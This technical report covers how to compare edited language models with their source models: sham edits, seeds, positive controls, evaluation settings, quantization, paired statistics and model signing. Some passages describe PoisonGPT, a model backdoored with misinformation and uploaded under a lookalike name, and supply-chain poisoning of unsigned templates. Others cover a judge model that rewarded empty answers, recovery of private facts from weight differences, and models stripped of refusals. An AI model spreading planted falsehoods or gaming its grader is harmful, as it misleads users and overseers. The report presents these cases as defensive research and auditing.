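Sham edits test what an edit contains, but they don't show whether the same method would work again. Random seeds can affect the starting weights, the order of the training data and the answers sampled during a search. A claim about the method therefore needs several edits made independently, although a single edited model is enough for a claim about that model.

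van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, measured this kind of variation in training from scratch. They added 45 runs to five existing ones, which gave ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Overall accuracy was generally consistent, and only two of the fifty runs stood out, both at the largest size and both with sudden spikes in training loss. The individual answers varied much more. On two of the tests, agreement between seeds, measured by Cohen's κ (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), settled at about 0.5. On a four-choice test where chance agreement is 25%, this would mean that two models give the same answer to only 62.5% of the questions.

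Edits to one checkpoint should vary less than separately trained models, since they share all the earlier training. Still, *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports that accuracy after fine-tuning had a variance of up to 18.22 across five seeds, a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. The difference between two single runs on that task would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, so a 5-point advantage in one run would be weak evidence that one method is better.

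An average can hide even larger differences between runs. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, an AI judge supplied the rewards, and five of ten runs of the same procedure collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge wrongly accepted. The average of the ten would not describe a typical run, but publishing each run's result would show which ones collapsed.

Three repeats may still be too few to estimate a method's average precisely. The three searches by Hu and colleagues gained 20.6 points on average, but the 95% confidence interval, again assuming a normal distribution, extends about 34 points on either side of that average.

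### The best of several attempts

Editors usually publish their best attempt. In the example above, the best sham gained 3.0 points, while the average gain was 1.0. If the real edit was also the best of ten, comparing it with the average sham gives it an unfair advantage. A fair comparison uses the same search for each sham and keeps the best of ten candidates.

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how a gain can shrink on problems that weren't used to choose the edit. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B access to its own weights, without letting it train, and asked it to improve itself at mathematics. In one session it ran 15 tests comparing edited and unedited weights, then submitted an edit that had gained 7.3 points on its practice problems. On 490 new problems the gain was 1.1 points. Choosing the edit by its practice results may not explain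 the whole drop, because the practice tests allowed 4,096 tokens per answer and the final test allowed 16,384.

In a later series of eight sessions, the model tested its chosen edit once on reserved problems before deciding whether to submit it. It withdrew in five sessions and submitted an edit in three. The best edit gained 6.6 points on the 490 new problems. This result is good evidence about that edited model but a much too optimistic forecast for another session, since the median session changed nothing. Readers can see this only because Fan and colleagues reported the withdrawals. They also disclosed that they had stopped three other sessions early and explained why.

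Testing an edit on new questions removes the luck in scoring. It can't show whether the search found an unusually good edit, but repeating the whole search can. Researchers still need sham edits to explain the gain. The 6.6-point edit added 0.5 to one set of biases throughout the model, so a simple sham would randomly add or subtract 0.5 at each of those biases.

### Positive controls

When an edit shows no effect, the ingredient may do nothing, or the experiment may be unable to detect what it does. A positive control distinguishes between these explanations by applying the same procedure to a change with a known effect.

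*PRISM* ran a positive control before interpreting its steering results, removing a direction already known to influence refusals. This changed Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour on held-out requests by 30.6 points, but Qwen3-32B's by only 3.4, so the study draws no causal conclusion about Qwen. Without the control, Qwen's steering results would have looked like a second confirmation.

Fan and colleagues built their positive control by damaging a model, which guaranteed that it had a fault. When a model fails to improve its ordinary weights, it may be bad at editing, or the weights may have no fault that an edit could fix. The researchers replaced eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with random noise and told the undamaged 27B model only that some values in a copy of its weights were corrupted.

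They first checked that the damage affected performance. The undamaged model scored 69.8% on a small set of easy problems. The damaged copy scored 70.8% with noise at 20 times the matrix's normal spread and 66.7% at 60 times. At 200 times it scored zero, so they used that strength. A weaker version would not have worked as a positive control, even though it replaced the same 139,264 weights.

The model found the damaged matrix and limited its extreme values, along with those in 19 other matrices. Fan and colleagues then tested the parts of this repair separately:

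| Version of the 27B model | Accuracy on 200 new problems |
|---|---|
| Undamaged | 58.5% |
| Damaged | 0.0% |
| Whole repair | 33.0% |
| Repair to the damaged matrix only | 55.0% |
| Repair to the other 19 matrices only | 0.5% |

The repair worked as a whole, but 19 of its 20 parts made the result worse. Comparing only the damaged and repaired models would not have revealed this. Fan and colleagues also checked that the model had not copied the original weights, which the session's software did not block it from opening. None of the model's code had opened them, and no repaired value in the damaged rows matched the original.

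Models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters failed to repair similar damage to themselves. The 9B model's code printed a spread for the damaged matrix about eight times that of any other, but the model's responses didn't mention it. The 27B model succeeded with the same tools, so the smaller models' failures weren't due to inadequate tools.

However, this positive control is fairly easy to detect. The largest weight in the damaged matrix was 1,397 times the typical one, compared with at most 162 times in the other matrices the model examined, so a simple search for outliers finds it. Detecting this damage is weak evidence that a model could find a subtle fault left by training. A positive control should be about as hard to detect as the effect under study, which may require several strengths of damage between 60 and 200.

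### When to release the sham models

Testing shams usually takes more compute than making them. Fan and colleagues' main evaluation used 3,920 answers per model, each up to 16,384 tokens long, so testing ten shams the same way would take 39,200 answers. Because the spread between shams matters, a publisher with a limited budget should generally test more shams with fewer answers each. When the real edit is compared with individual shams, it needs the same number of answers as each sham so that its score is equally noisy.

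A script and a list of seeds are enough when a formula produces the sham from public weights. Shihab and colleagues publish their five seeds, the exact model revisions and a manifest of the edits, but no weights. Random number generators can differ between software versions, so a hash of each random vector is also useful. The vectors themselves are often small enough to publish. Ten matched shams of the Qwen edit would take about 87 KB if stored as r and the nonzero entries of v for both layers.

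The publisher should release the weights of shams made by training or by an AI agent, because the same seed may not reproduce them on other hardware and repeating the work can be expensive. If the training used adapters, releasing only those is enough. The same applies when the intervention data must stay private. Ten full copies of an 8-billion-parameter model take about 160 GB in 16-bit format, a modest amount of storage if the main claim depends on them.

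Some comparison models are worth releasing for other people's experiments. Van der Wal and colleagues published about 7,000 checkpoints, along with the shuffled training data for each seed. A group that can't afford to train even one of these models can apply its edit to ten versions of the same small model and see whether the effect depends on the seed. The largest model has only 410 million weights, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

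## Running both models under the same conditions

Sham edits, like real ones, are informative only if the experimenter tests them in the same way as the pre-edit checkpoint. Shihab and colleagues report two GSM8K scores for the same unedited Llama 3.1 8B, 57.8% and 72.3%. Both runs used the same eight worked examples and allowed 512 new tokens per answer. In the first run, the model wrote one answer by always choosing its most likely next token, which is called greedy decoding. In the second, it wrote five answers with some randomness, and a majority vote decided among them. Here are both scores, with those of the model after the attention edit described in the previous section:

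| | One greedy answer | Majority of five sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 57.8% | 72.3% |
| Edited | 32.7% | 42.5% |
| Drop | 25.1 points | 29.8 points |

Comparing the unedited model's 72.3% with the edited model's 32.7%, which is in a different column, would give a drop of 39.6 points. In the sum D = E + U + R + N, that drop consists of E = −29.8 and R = −9.8. The opposite mismatch would give a drop of only 15.3 points. Shihab and colleagues avoid both errors by comparing scores only within a column.

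The effect also differs by almost 5 points between the columns. As with the Qwen edit, E depends on which settings the two models share, and those settings may suit one model better than the other.

### Templates and system prompts

A chat template can put the source model at a disadvantage even when both models use it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* tested Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500 with and without Qwen's official template. The base models, which had not trained on the template, scored much lower with it. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, but largely to the level the model had reached before this training with greedy decoding and no template.

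When training has taught the edited model a prompt template that is new to the source model, both models can be run with and without it. If the gain appears only with the template, the edited model probably learned to use the template rather than to do better mathematics. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) warns that prompt formatting can substantially shift the baseline of Qwen's mathematics models.

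Templates may add text that the user never typed. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the prompt for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct opens with a system message that names the model and its maker, while the prompt for two DeepSeek models has no such message. If the publisher of an edited model rewords or deletes a default message, the original and edited models will receive different text before the same question. Saving one complete prompt per model, as the model received it, makes this difference visible.

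### Sampling settings and the token limit

The probability of sampling a token is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the token's logit and T is the temperature. If an edit doubles every logit, sampling from the edited model at temperature 1 is the same as sampling from the source model at 0.5. The edit could raise the score without changing how the model ranks tokens. Running the source model at several temperatures would reveal this.

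Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, varied the temperature from 0 to 1 for nine models, and accuracy changed by up to 15 points. Varying top-p, a setting that excludes unlikely tokens, changed accuracy by up to 8 points. They recommend finding the best temperature for each model, whereas a strict control would use the same temperature for the source and edited models. Sharing settings measures the edit's effect for someone who already runs the source model with those settings. Tuning each model separately shows whether the edited model can outperform the source model at its best, provided that the experimenter searches equally hard for both and tunes them on questions outside the test.

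A repetition penalty makes a model less likely to reuse tokens. If the source model loops, as Qwen3.5-0.8B does in thinking mode, and the edited model no longer does, the penalty might stop the source model's looping but do little for the edited model, which would shrink the edit's gain. The penalty could also hurt a model that has to copy the same numbers through a long calculation.

The token limit can reverse the sign of a result. Suppose a source model can solve 60% of the questions and its edited version 58%. A fifth of the source model's correct answers need more than 4,000 tokens, but only a twentieth of the edited model's do. With a generous limit, the edit lowers the score by 2 points. With a limit of 4,000, the scores are 48% and 55%, so the edit seems to raise the score by 7 points. A release should therefore report how many of each model's answers reached the limit.

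### Parsers and evaluation software

Before an answer can be graded, a program called a parser has to find it in the model's output. Training often teaches a model to put its answer where the parser looks, so an edited model may gain points for answers that the source model could also produce. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), a study of how much of the gain from reinforcement learning is due to answer format, describes an easily missed step in the evaluation code for Qwen2.5-Math. If the correct answer is a letter from A to E and the parser returns something else, the code searches the text again for a letter. A model that writes "C" in its reasoning but puts the value of option C in the final box may get credit only with this step. Two groups could therefore use the same parser and get different scores because one omitted the second search.

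Copying the source model's score from its publisher's page is risky because the publisher probably used different software. Hochlehnert and colleagues list seven models that groups made from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B by reinforcement learning. The groups reported the same temperature and token limit but used four evaluation programs and sampled 5 to 64 answers per question. When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested models from this family in a single setup, only DeepScaleR showed robust gains across the tests. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, it scored 37.0%, compared with 28.7% for the source model. Open-RS1, whose makers had reported large gains, scored 28.9%.

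They also compared two evaluation programs while keeping the models, hardware and sampling settings fixed. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% on AIME 2024 in both, but S1.1-7B scored 22.2% in one and 17.7% in the other. Over three runs of 30 problems, that difference is about four answers out of 90, so some of it may be chance.

### Rounding, batches and hardware

Greedy decoding involves no random choices, so repeated runs ought to give identical answers. Often they don't, because computers round after each addition and the result can depend on the order of the numbers. Yuan and colleagues give an example in bf16, which works out as

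(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0078
(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 = 1

The next number after 1 that bf16 can store is about 1.0078. The two small numbers add up to just over half of that gap, so the first sum rounds up. In the second sum, each is too small on its own and gets rounded away.

The order in which numbers are added affects rounding, and it depends on the type of graphics processor, the number of processors sharing the work, and the batch size, which is how many questions the software handles at once. If two candidate tokens have nearly equal logits, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

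Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 setups, combining two processor types, two processor counts and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of two models' accuracy across the setups, in percentage points. The fp16 format is the same size as bf16 but keeps more digits.

| Model and test | bf16 | fp16 | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
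| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |

The DeepSeek model writes long reasoning before it answers, so rounding differences have more chances to change the result. An edit that makes a model write longer reasoning can therefore make its score less repeatable than the source model's.

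Yuan and colleagues also found variation with random sampling, but the evidence that rounding causes it is weaker. With 16 sampled answers per question in bf16, the DeepSeek model's average AIME score had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six setups. Sampling chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points on a 30-problem test, and the standard deviation was still 1.2 points with 32-bit arithmetic.

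On a shared server, the batch size can depend on how many other people are using the server, so an experimenter may be unable to control it. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines (2025) studied the variation that batching causes. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared two number formats, bf16 and fp16, on identical hardware. Between 49% and 100% of greedy outputs differed, depending on the model and the test. Outputs with different text often lead to the same result. On a programming test, only 26.2% of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's outputs were identical, but 97.6% had the same pass or fail result. On GSM8K, however, 19% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers switched between right and wrong.

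Some software loads each model in the format its publisher saved, so an experimenter can introduce a difference without noticing. If the source model was saved in bf16 and the edited model in fp16, they will run in different numerical formats by default.

For a single greedy run, Yuan and colleagues recommend 32-bit arithmetic, which takes about twice the memory and time of bf16. Otherwise, they recommend several sampled runs with error bars. Their software stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32, which uses 34% less memory than a full 32-bit run. Using 32-bit arithmetic in only part of the model is less dependable. When Du and colleagues extended 32-bit arithmetic from the final step to earlier layers, the share of identical outputs fell from 63% to 44%. At a minimum, both models should run in the same format, on the same type and number of processors, and with the same batch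 size.

### An edit that quantization reversed

Quantization rounds the weights much more coarsely than these formats do, and it can undo an edit. The company Perplexity fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-70B to remove its political censorship and released the result as R1-1776-70B. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched for topics the new model would still refuse to discuss. They wrote the start of the model's answer so that it would continue by listing forbidden topics, then tested each topic with six ordinary requests. They counted a topic as refused if the model declined at least half of the requests.

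The 8-bit version refused ten groups of topics, none of which the bf16 version refused. Perplexity had evaluated the unquantized model during development, but one of its engineers confirmed that the public service was running the quantized one. The company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

An outsider who compared DeepSeek's model with the 8-bit version would have concluded that the edit had largely failed, but with the bf16 version they would have seen signs that it worked. In the unlearning experiments described earlier, however, 8-bit compression brought back little of the removed knowledge, so the number of bits alone doesn't reliably predict whether an edit will survive quantization.

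### When only a quantized edited model exists

Some publishers release only a quantized edited model. As with the compressed sources discussed earlier, the control is then the source model with identical quantization, run in the same program. Suppose the scores are:

| | 16-bit | Quantized |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 60% | 55% |
| Edited model | not released | 57% |

The edited model is 3 points worse than the 16-bit source model but 2 points better than the quantized source model. The 2-point improvement is the effect of the edit among quantized models.

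Quantization lowered the source model's score by 5 points, but adding 5 points to the edited model's score doesn't give a reliable estimate for its missing 16-bit version. The resulting 62% would assume that quantization harms both models equally, which Perplexity's case shows can be badly wrong. Converting the edited file back to 16 bits doesn't help either, because the rounding has already discarded the original values. Claims should therefore be limited to the quantized pair.

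If the publisher doesn't say how it quantized the model, an outsider can usually narrow the possibilities by checking the number format of each array in the file. The outsider can then quantize the source model in several plausible ways and test each version. If those versions scored between 53% and 58%, the edited model's score of 57% would be weak evidence that the edit improved performance.

### A control that runs badly

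If the source model runs under unsuitable settings, gains that better settings would have brought can look like an effect of the edit. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025) that this may have happened in most of the seven popular reinforcement learning papers they examined. They compared each paper's score for the model before reinforcement learning with the developer's figures or a standardised evaluation.

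One of the seven was *Spurious Rewards*, in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It reported a MATH-500 score of about 49% for the untrained model, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%, and two other papers had reported 63.6% and 64.8%. The next table shows how much of each gain would remain if the trained models' scores were right and only the baseline was wrong. The gains come from the version of the paper that Chandak and colleagues quote, so the first gain differs slightly from the 29.1 points given earlier.

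| What the training rewarded | Reported gain | Implied final score | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 77.8% | 13.5 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | 73.6% | 9.3 |
| Random answers | 21.4 | 70.4% | 6.1 |
| Answers in the right format | 16.4 | 65.4% | 1.1 |

With the higher baseline, the gain from rewarding format almost disappears. The gap between correct and random rewards stays at 7.4 points because the baseline cancels out, as it did in the earlier calculation with ten shams.

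A reader on the forum LessWrong, where the analysis also appeared, objected that better settings might have added 15 points to the trained models as well, in which case the reported gains would be about right. Settling this would require testing the trained models under the better settings. The analysts agreed that this would be ideal but said that, as far as they knew, the papers had not released those models. The low baselines are a good reason to doubt the size of the gains, but they don't show that the gains were false.

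A low baseline can also exaggerate an effect that is probably real. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that training on a single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the untrained model at 51.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points between runs. With that baseline, the gain would be about 22 points instead of 37.6, which is still large.

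The dispute over random rewards also remains open partly because the competing studies were run under different conditions. Gupta and Joshi point out that the studies used different prompts, models and training settings.

### Why total scores are not enough

Suppose the source model answers 250 of 500 questions correctly and the edited model answers 260, a gain of 2 percentage points. The edited model correctly answered 20 questions that the source model had missed, but missed 10 that the source model had answered correctly. The other 470 results did not change.

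Readers who see only the two totals have to treat them as independent samples. Near 50%, the standard error of each score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 0.0224

and the standard error of the difference is

√(0.0224² + 0.0224²) = 0.032, or 3.2 points

Readers who have the result for each question can do better. Let d be 1 for a question the edited model gained, −1 for one it lost, and 0 for the rest. The average of d is (20 − 10)/500 = 0.02, and the average of d² is (20 + 10)/500 = 0.06. The variance of d is the second number minus the square of the first, so the standard error of the average is

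√((0.06 − 0.02²) / 500) = 0.011, or 1.1 points

The paired figure is much smaller because both models answered the same questions, and subtracting question by question removes most of the variation due to difficulty. Pairing narrows the 95% confidence interval for the gain from between −4.2 and 8.2 points to between −0.1 and 4.1. The evidence for an improvement is still only moderate. If each of the 30 changed questions were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would happen about 10% of the time.

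Readers can't work out from the total scores that the edit gained 20 questions and lost 10. An edit that gained 60 and lost 50 would also raise the score from 250 to 260, but it would change the result on more than a fifth of the questions, and its paired standard error would be 2.1 points.

Some results would change even if the model were not edited. If switching between bf16 and fp16 changed 19% of results, as in Du and colleagues' GSM8K test, the results on 95 of 500 questions would change. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, the net difference would have a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. It is therefore worth running the source model twice and counting how many results change between the runs. If each question has several sampled answers, the experimenter should average each model's results on that question before subtracting one model's average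 from the other's.

The full text of both models' answers is even more useful than a list of right and wrong marks, because outsiders can apply another parser, count truncated answers, and look for formatting mistakes without running either model.

### A full record of the run

The September 2026 paper by Shihab and colleagues is a good example of what to record. The left column of this table follows the paper's description of the release, and the right column gives a use for each item.

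| Item in the release | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Exact model and tokenizer revisions | Both arms used the intended files |
| Number format and software versions | Neither model ran with different rounding or code |
| Prompts and the order of worked examples | Both models read the same text |
| Generation and stopping settings | Neither model had more room or randomness |
| Parser versions | The same rules graded both models |
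| Every answer, labelled by question, seed and edit | The paired calculation, and grading with another parser |
| Scripts that rebuild each table | The published numbers follow from the answers |

A result counts only if the unedited model has a result for the same question, a checksum confirms the list of questions, and an identity edit passes. The identity edit loads, decomposes, rebuilds and saves the weights, then runs the model, without intentionally changing anything. If the outputs then differ by more than the allowed rounding error, the code has a fault, such as a transposed matrix or the wrong number format. Shihab and colleagues do not exclude any result because of its score.

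Readers can also use individual answers to resolve ambiguities in a paper. One of the paper's tables reports a GSM8K drop of 34.3 points for editing layers 16 to 24 of Llama together, without specifying which matrices were changed. Elsewhere, the drop is 25.1 points for the attention edit above and 32.4 when the edit also covers the other attention matrices and the MLPs. Since each answer is labeled with its edit, readers could check which edit produced the 34.3-point drop.

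*MGE-PO* (2026), a paper on training models for mathematics, is unusually explicit about lacking such a record. Its appendix states that its Qwen2.5 tests have no documented question lists, model revisions, prompt templates, grader versions or answer-extraction rules. It also mentions a "4k" setting without explaining what it controlled. If that was a token limit, it could have affected one model much more than another, but readers cannot check.

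## Signatures, and what can stand in for withheld material

The hashes in a release are useful only if readers can tell who published them and whether anyone has replaced them since. Someone who takes over a repository can change both a file and its listed hash. A digital signature makes this detectable, but it proves little else about an edited model.

### How a digital signature works

A signer has two linked keys, a private one kept secret and a public one that anyone may have. *Sentry* (2025) explains that the signer hashes the material and then signs the short hash, which is much quicker than signing gigabytes of weights directly.

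RSA, an older signature scheme, shows the idea with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the file's hash is 4. The signer raises the hash to the power of the private key and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

4⁷ = 16,384, remainder 16

The signature is 16. Anyone can check it with the public key:

16³ = 4,096, remainder 4

The result matches the file's hash, so the signature is valid. If someone alters the file and its hash becomes 5, the signature still gives 4, so the check fails. Signing the altered file requires the private key. Anyone could find a key this small by trial and error, but real RSA keys have hundreds of digits.

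This arithmetic ties a signature to a key but doesn't show whose key it is. To identify the owner, readers need a certificate, in which an authority states that a public key belongs to a particular person or organisation.

### Signing a whole model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a signing format for models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it covers the weights, configuration and tokenizer together. With Sigstore, a signing service that many software projects use, the steps are:

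1. The signing tool hashes every file in the model's folder.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, using a fixed layout so that the same files always produce the same text.
3. The signer logs in, and Sigstore issues a certificate linking that login to a new public key. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
4. The tool signs the manifest and saves the manifest, signature and certificate in a small file beside the model.
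5. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log.
6. A user downloads the model and tells the tool which signer to expect. The tool checks the certificate, the signature and the log entry, then hashes the files again and compares them with the manifest.

According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the log lets users verify a model after the certificate has expired and lets a company watch for models signed in its name without permission. The OpenSSF format also accepts ordinary long-lived keys and self-signed certificates. With either, a reader has to confirm whose key it is some other way.

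If verification succeeds, this signer signed these files and nobody has changed them since. The guarantee doesn't cover changes made before signing. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns that an insider could tamper with a model between training and publication, and recommends signing at both points.

The guarantee also covers only the files in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that publishers often sign only some files, such as the weights, and leave prompt templates and configuration unsigned. A signature on the Qwen model's weights, for example, would stay valid if someone changed the default for thinking mode.

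A signature also does not carry over to converted copies. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that every transformation needs new hashes and a new signature. Even harmless repackaging makes verification fail, though a reader could still recognise the model if the signed manifest included tensor hashes.

### PoisonGPT

In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin edited GPT-J-6B to spread misinformation on one subject while performing as before on others, as described in *PoisonGPT*. Standard benchmarks did not detect the change. They uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the research group that made GPT-J. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the page carried a warning that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only. But the page did not disclose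 that the model would give false information.

A signature would have helped only users who checked it against EleutherAI's real identity, because that check would have failed. The uploaders could have validly signed the model under the misspelled name EleuterAI, and verification would have succeeded for anyone who copied that name from the page. A missing signature would have been suspicious only if EleutherAI signed all its models. CoSAI attaches the same condition to its claim that signing prevents impersonation.

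Even the right signer's name would not have revealed the false fact. Comparing the weights with those of the original GPT-J would at least have shown that someone had edited them, and where.

A misleading control can also have a valid signature. In the earlier example of a hidden fine-tuning step, the group could sign a manifest that falsely lists the public base as the pre-edit checkpoint.

### A signed description of the edit

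Signing such a statement is still worthwhile because it commits the publisher to one account that others can test. CoSAI separates claims about a model's identity (this hash belongs to this model) from claims about its origin (this process turned these inputs into this model) and its properties (this model got this score). Readers decide which signers to believe, and can trust a signer less after a false claim. The origin claim is the most useful for a control because a weight comparison or a re-run can contradict it.

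Below is a possible manifest for the Qwen edit. The format is invented, the file and array names are illustrative, and the dots stand for full hashes.

```
files:
  model.safetensors:       sha256 ...
  config.json:             sha256 ...
  tokenizer.json:          sha256 ...
  chat_template.jinja:     sha256 ...
source_model:
  repository:              Qwen/Qwen3.5-0.8B
  revision:                ... (40 characters)
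pre_edit_checkpoint:
  same_as_source:          yes
  tensor_hashes:           pre_edit_tensors.json, sha256 ...
edit:
  arrays:                  layers.15.mlp.down_proj.weight
                           layers.19.mlp.down_proj.weight
  positions_addressed:     131072
  values_changed:          130188
  strength:                6
  code:                    repository, commit ...
  software:                environment.lock, sha256 ...
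intervention_data:
  contrasting_texts:       8 texts, sha256 ..., public
  practice_questions:      sha256 ..., public
  candidates_tried:        search_log.jsonl, sha256 ..., public
comparison_models:
  random_directions:       shams.safetensors, sha256 ...
evaluation:
  settings:                thinking on, temperature 0.6, limit 32768
  answers:                 answers.jsonl, sha256 ...
```

The source model and the pre-edit checkpoint are the same here, but they have separate entries because a publisher who has to fill in both is less likely to overlook a private training step. Each entry under intervention_data ends with its access status. A publisher who can't release the practice questions would write "sealed" or "on request" and keep the hash.

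The simplest way to sign this description is to save it in the model's folder before running the OpenSSF tool. The tool hashes every file there, so the signature covers the description without any change to the format. However, the tool confirms only that the file is unchanged, so it won't detect a missing revision or an incorrect source model name.

### Which standards have the fields

A standard set of fields would let software check these entries automatically. The OpenSSF format keeps its list of hashes in an in-toto statement, a general format for signed claims about software. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes an envelope that holds the statement and its signature, and an outer bundle that adds the material needed to verify them. CoSAI suggests adding fields to the statement for information such as a model card, but it doesn't define any for edits.

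C2PA is a standard best known for recording the origin of images and video. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* treats a fine-tuned model as having two "ingredients", the base model and the fine-tuning data, each with a hash. An earlier checkpoint can also be an ingredient. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording how someone built a piece of software. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists the contents of SLSA's records.

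| | OpenSSF Model Signing | C2PA guidance | SLSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | No specific field | Hashed ingredient | Hash of a dependency |
| Intervention data | Training data sources planned | Hashed ingredient | Hash of a dependency |
| Layers and edit settings | No specific field | No specific field | Could go under parameters |
| Code and software | No specific field | Attestation of software and device | Build instructions and environment |

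The OpenSSF column follows the June 2025 description, which still listed even the optional section for custom fields as future work. SLSA comes closest to covering everything, but its fields are generic, so a publisher could fill in the parameters without mentioning a layer and still have a valid record.

Software bills of materials, which list a product's components, are not enough. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined several specifications, including CycloneDX's version for machine learning. None required a record of the data used to calibrate a compressed model, or enough detail about the software environment for someone else to recreate it. C2PA also notes that files in SPDX 2.3, another such format, are unsigned, so an attacker could alter their checksums. Edited models need an agreed list of mandatory fields, which any of these formats could carry.

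### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Google's model hub Kaggle tried a prototype that signs models automatically during upload, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). IBM signs its Granite models but still labels the signing feature experimental.

Signature checking has spread more slowly than signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (July 2026) reports that operators who download signed models still have to set up verification manually. Publishers on open hubs rarely sign the whole release, according to the August 2026 paper on conjunctive poisoning. So by late 2026, a few large companies signed routinely, but someone downloading an edited model from a small group on Hugging Face probably found no signature.

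Automatic signing at upload would quickly increase the number of signed models, but each signature would identify only the account that uploaded the files. Kaggle's method would have signed PoisonGPT under its uploader's account name. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) notes that hubs give no indication that an uploaded model matches what its makers intended in training. To show that it does, someone has to sign the model during training or editing.

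### Reasons for holding material back

A complete manifest can refer to files the publisher doesn't release. Some intervention data are hazardous, such as the biology papers used to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge. Other data are private, such as the personal information that some edits are meant to remove from a model.

Licences can also prevent release, and their terms are often hard to find. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found no licence file for 96.5% of 3,338 datasets and 93.4% of 6,664 models. Some of these repositories may state their terms elsewhere, but a publisher may not be able to tell whether they are allowed to redistribute someone else's data.

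Sometimes the problem is the edited model itself, as when the edit stops it from refusing requests. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that Hugging Face lists more than 6,000 such models, up from about 600 in 2024.

### When the weights reveal the data

Keeping the intervention data private does little good if it can be recovered from the weights, and two lines of research suggest that it can. In *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared weights from before and after an edit and recovered more than 99% of the edited subjects in a test on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Their method picks subjects from a list of candidates that includes the right ones, so it is better at confirming a suspected subject than at discovering an unknown one.

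In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used only the edited weights to identify the answer an edit had written into the model, with accuracy between 88% and just under 100% across four models. They also used them to restore the original answer for up to 94% of edits to GPT-2 XL, but at most 63% of edits to Qwen2.5 7B. If the edit was meant to hide a private fact, the original answer is what the publisher wanted to protect.

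Both studies focus on methods such as ROME, which write facts into a few matrices, so the results may not hold for fine-tuning that changes every weight. For ROME-style edits, though, a publisher who releases both the edited model and its pre-edit checkpoint has probably revealed the edited facts too. Withholding the weight difference doesn't prevent this, because anyone can subtract one model's weights from the other's.

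This is especially awkward for private data. Sun and colleagues point out that someone who has only the original model may not know where to look for a secret among billions of weights, but the weight difference shows them where. As a defence, they propose mixing decoys into the edit so that the analysis points to the wrong subjects. But decoys make the edit a worse control, because part of the weight change is then unrelated to the fact under study. A publisher who uses them should say so and add the same decoys to the sham edits.

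Publishing only the edited model is also a poor way to protect a secret. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) finds that edits suppress the original facts without erasing them. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) describes a way to recover pre-edit knowledge using only prompts.

But if a publisher declares which facts an edit changed, an auditor can use the leak to test whether the weight difference fits those facts and whether the edit seems to have changed others.

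### Openness and restraint

Outsiders found several of the errors described in this report because they had the materials. Gupta and colleagues found the mixed keys in ROME by reading its code, and a stranger exposed the low baseline for the Qwen edit by rerunning the model with other settings. A publisher can't easily predict who will notice such errors, so they are more likely to go unnoticed if only a few approved reviewers have access. Withholding material also protects little when similar material is already widely available. Hugging Face has more than 6,000 models that no longer refuse requests, so withholding one more made by a known method would hardly hinder anyone.

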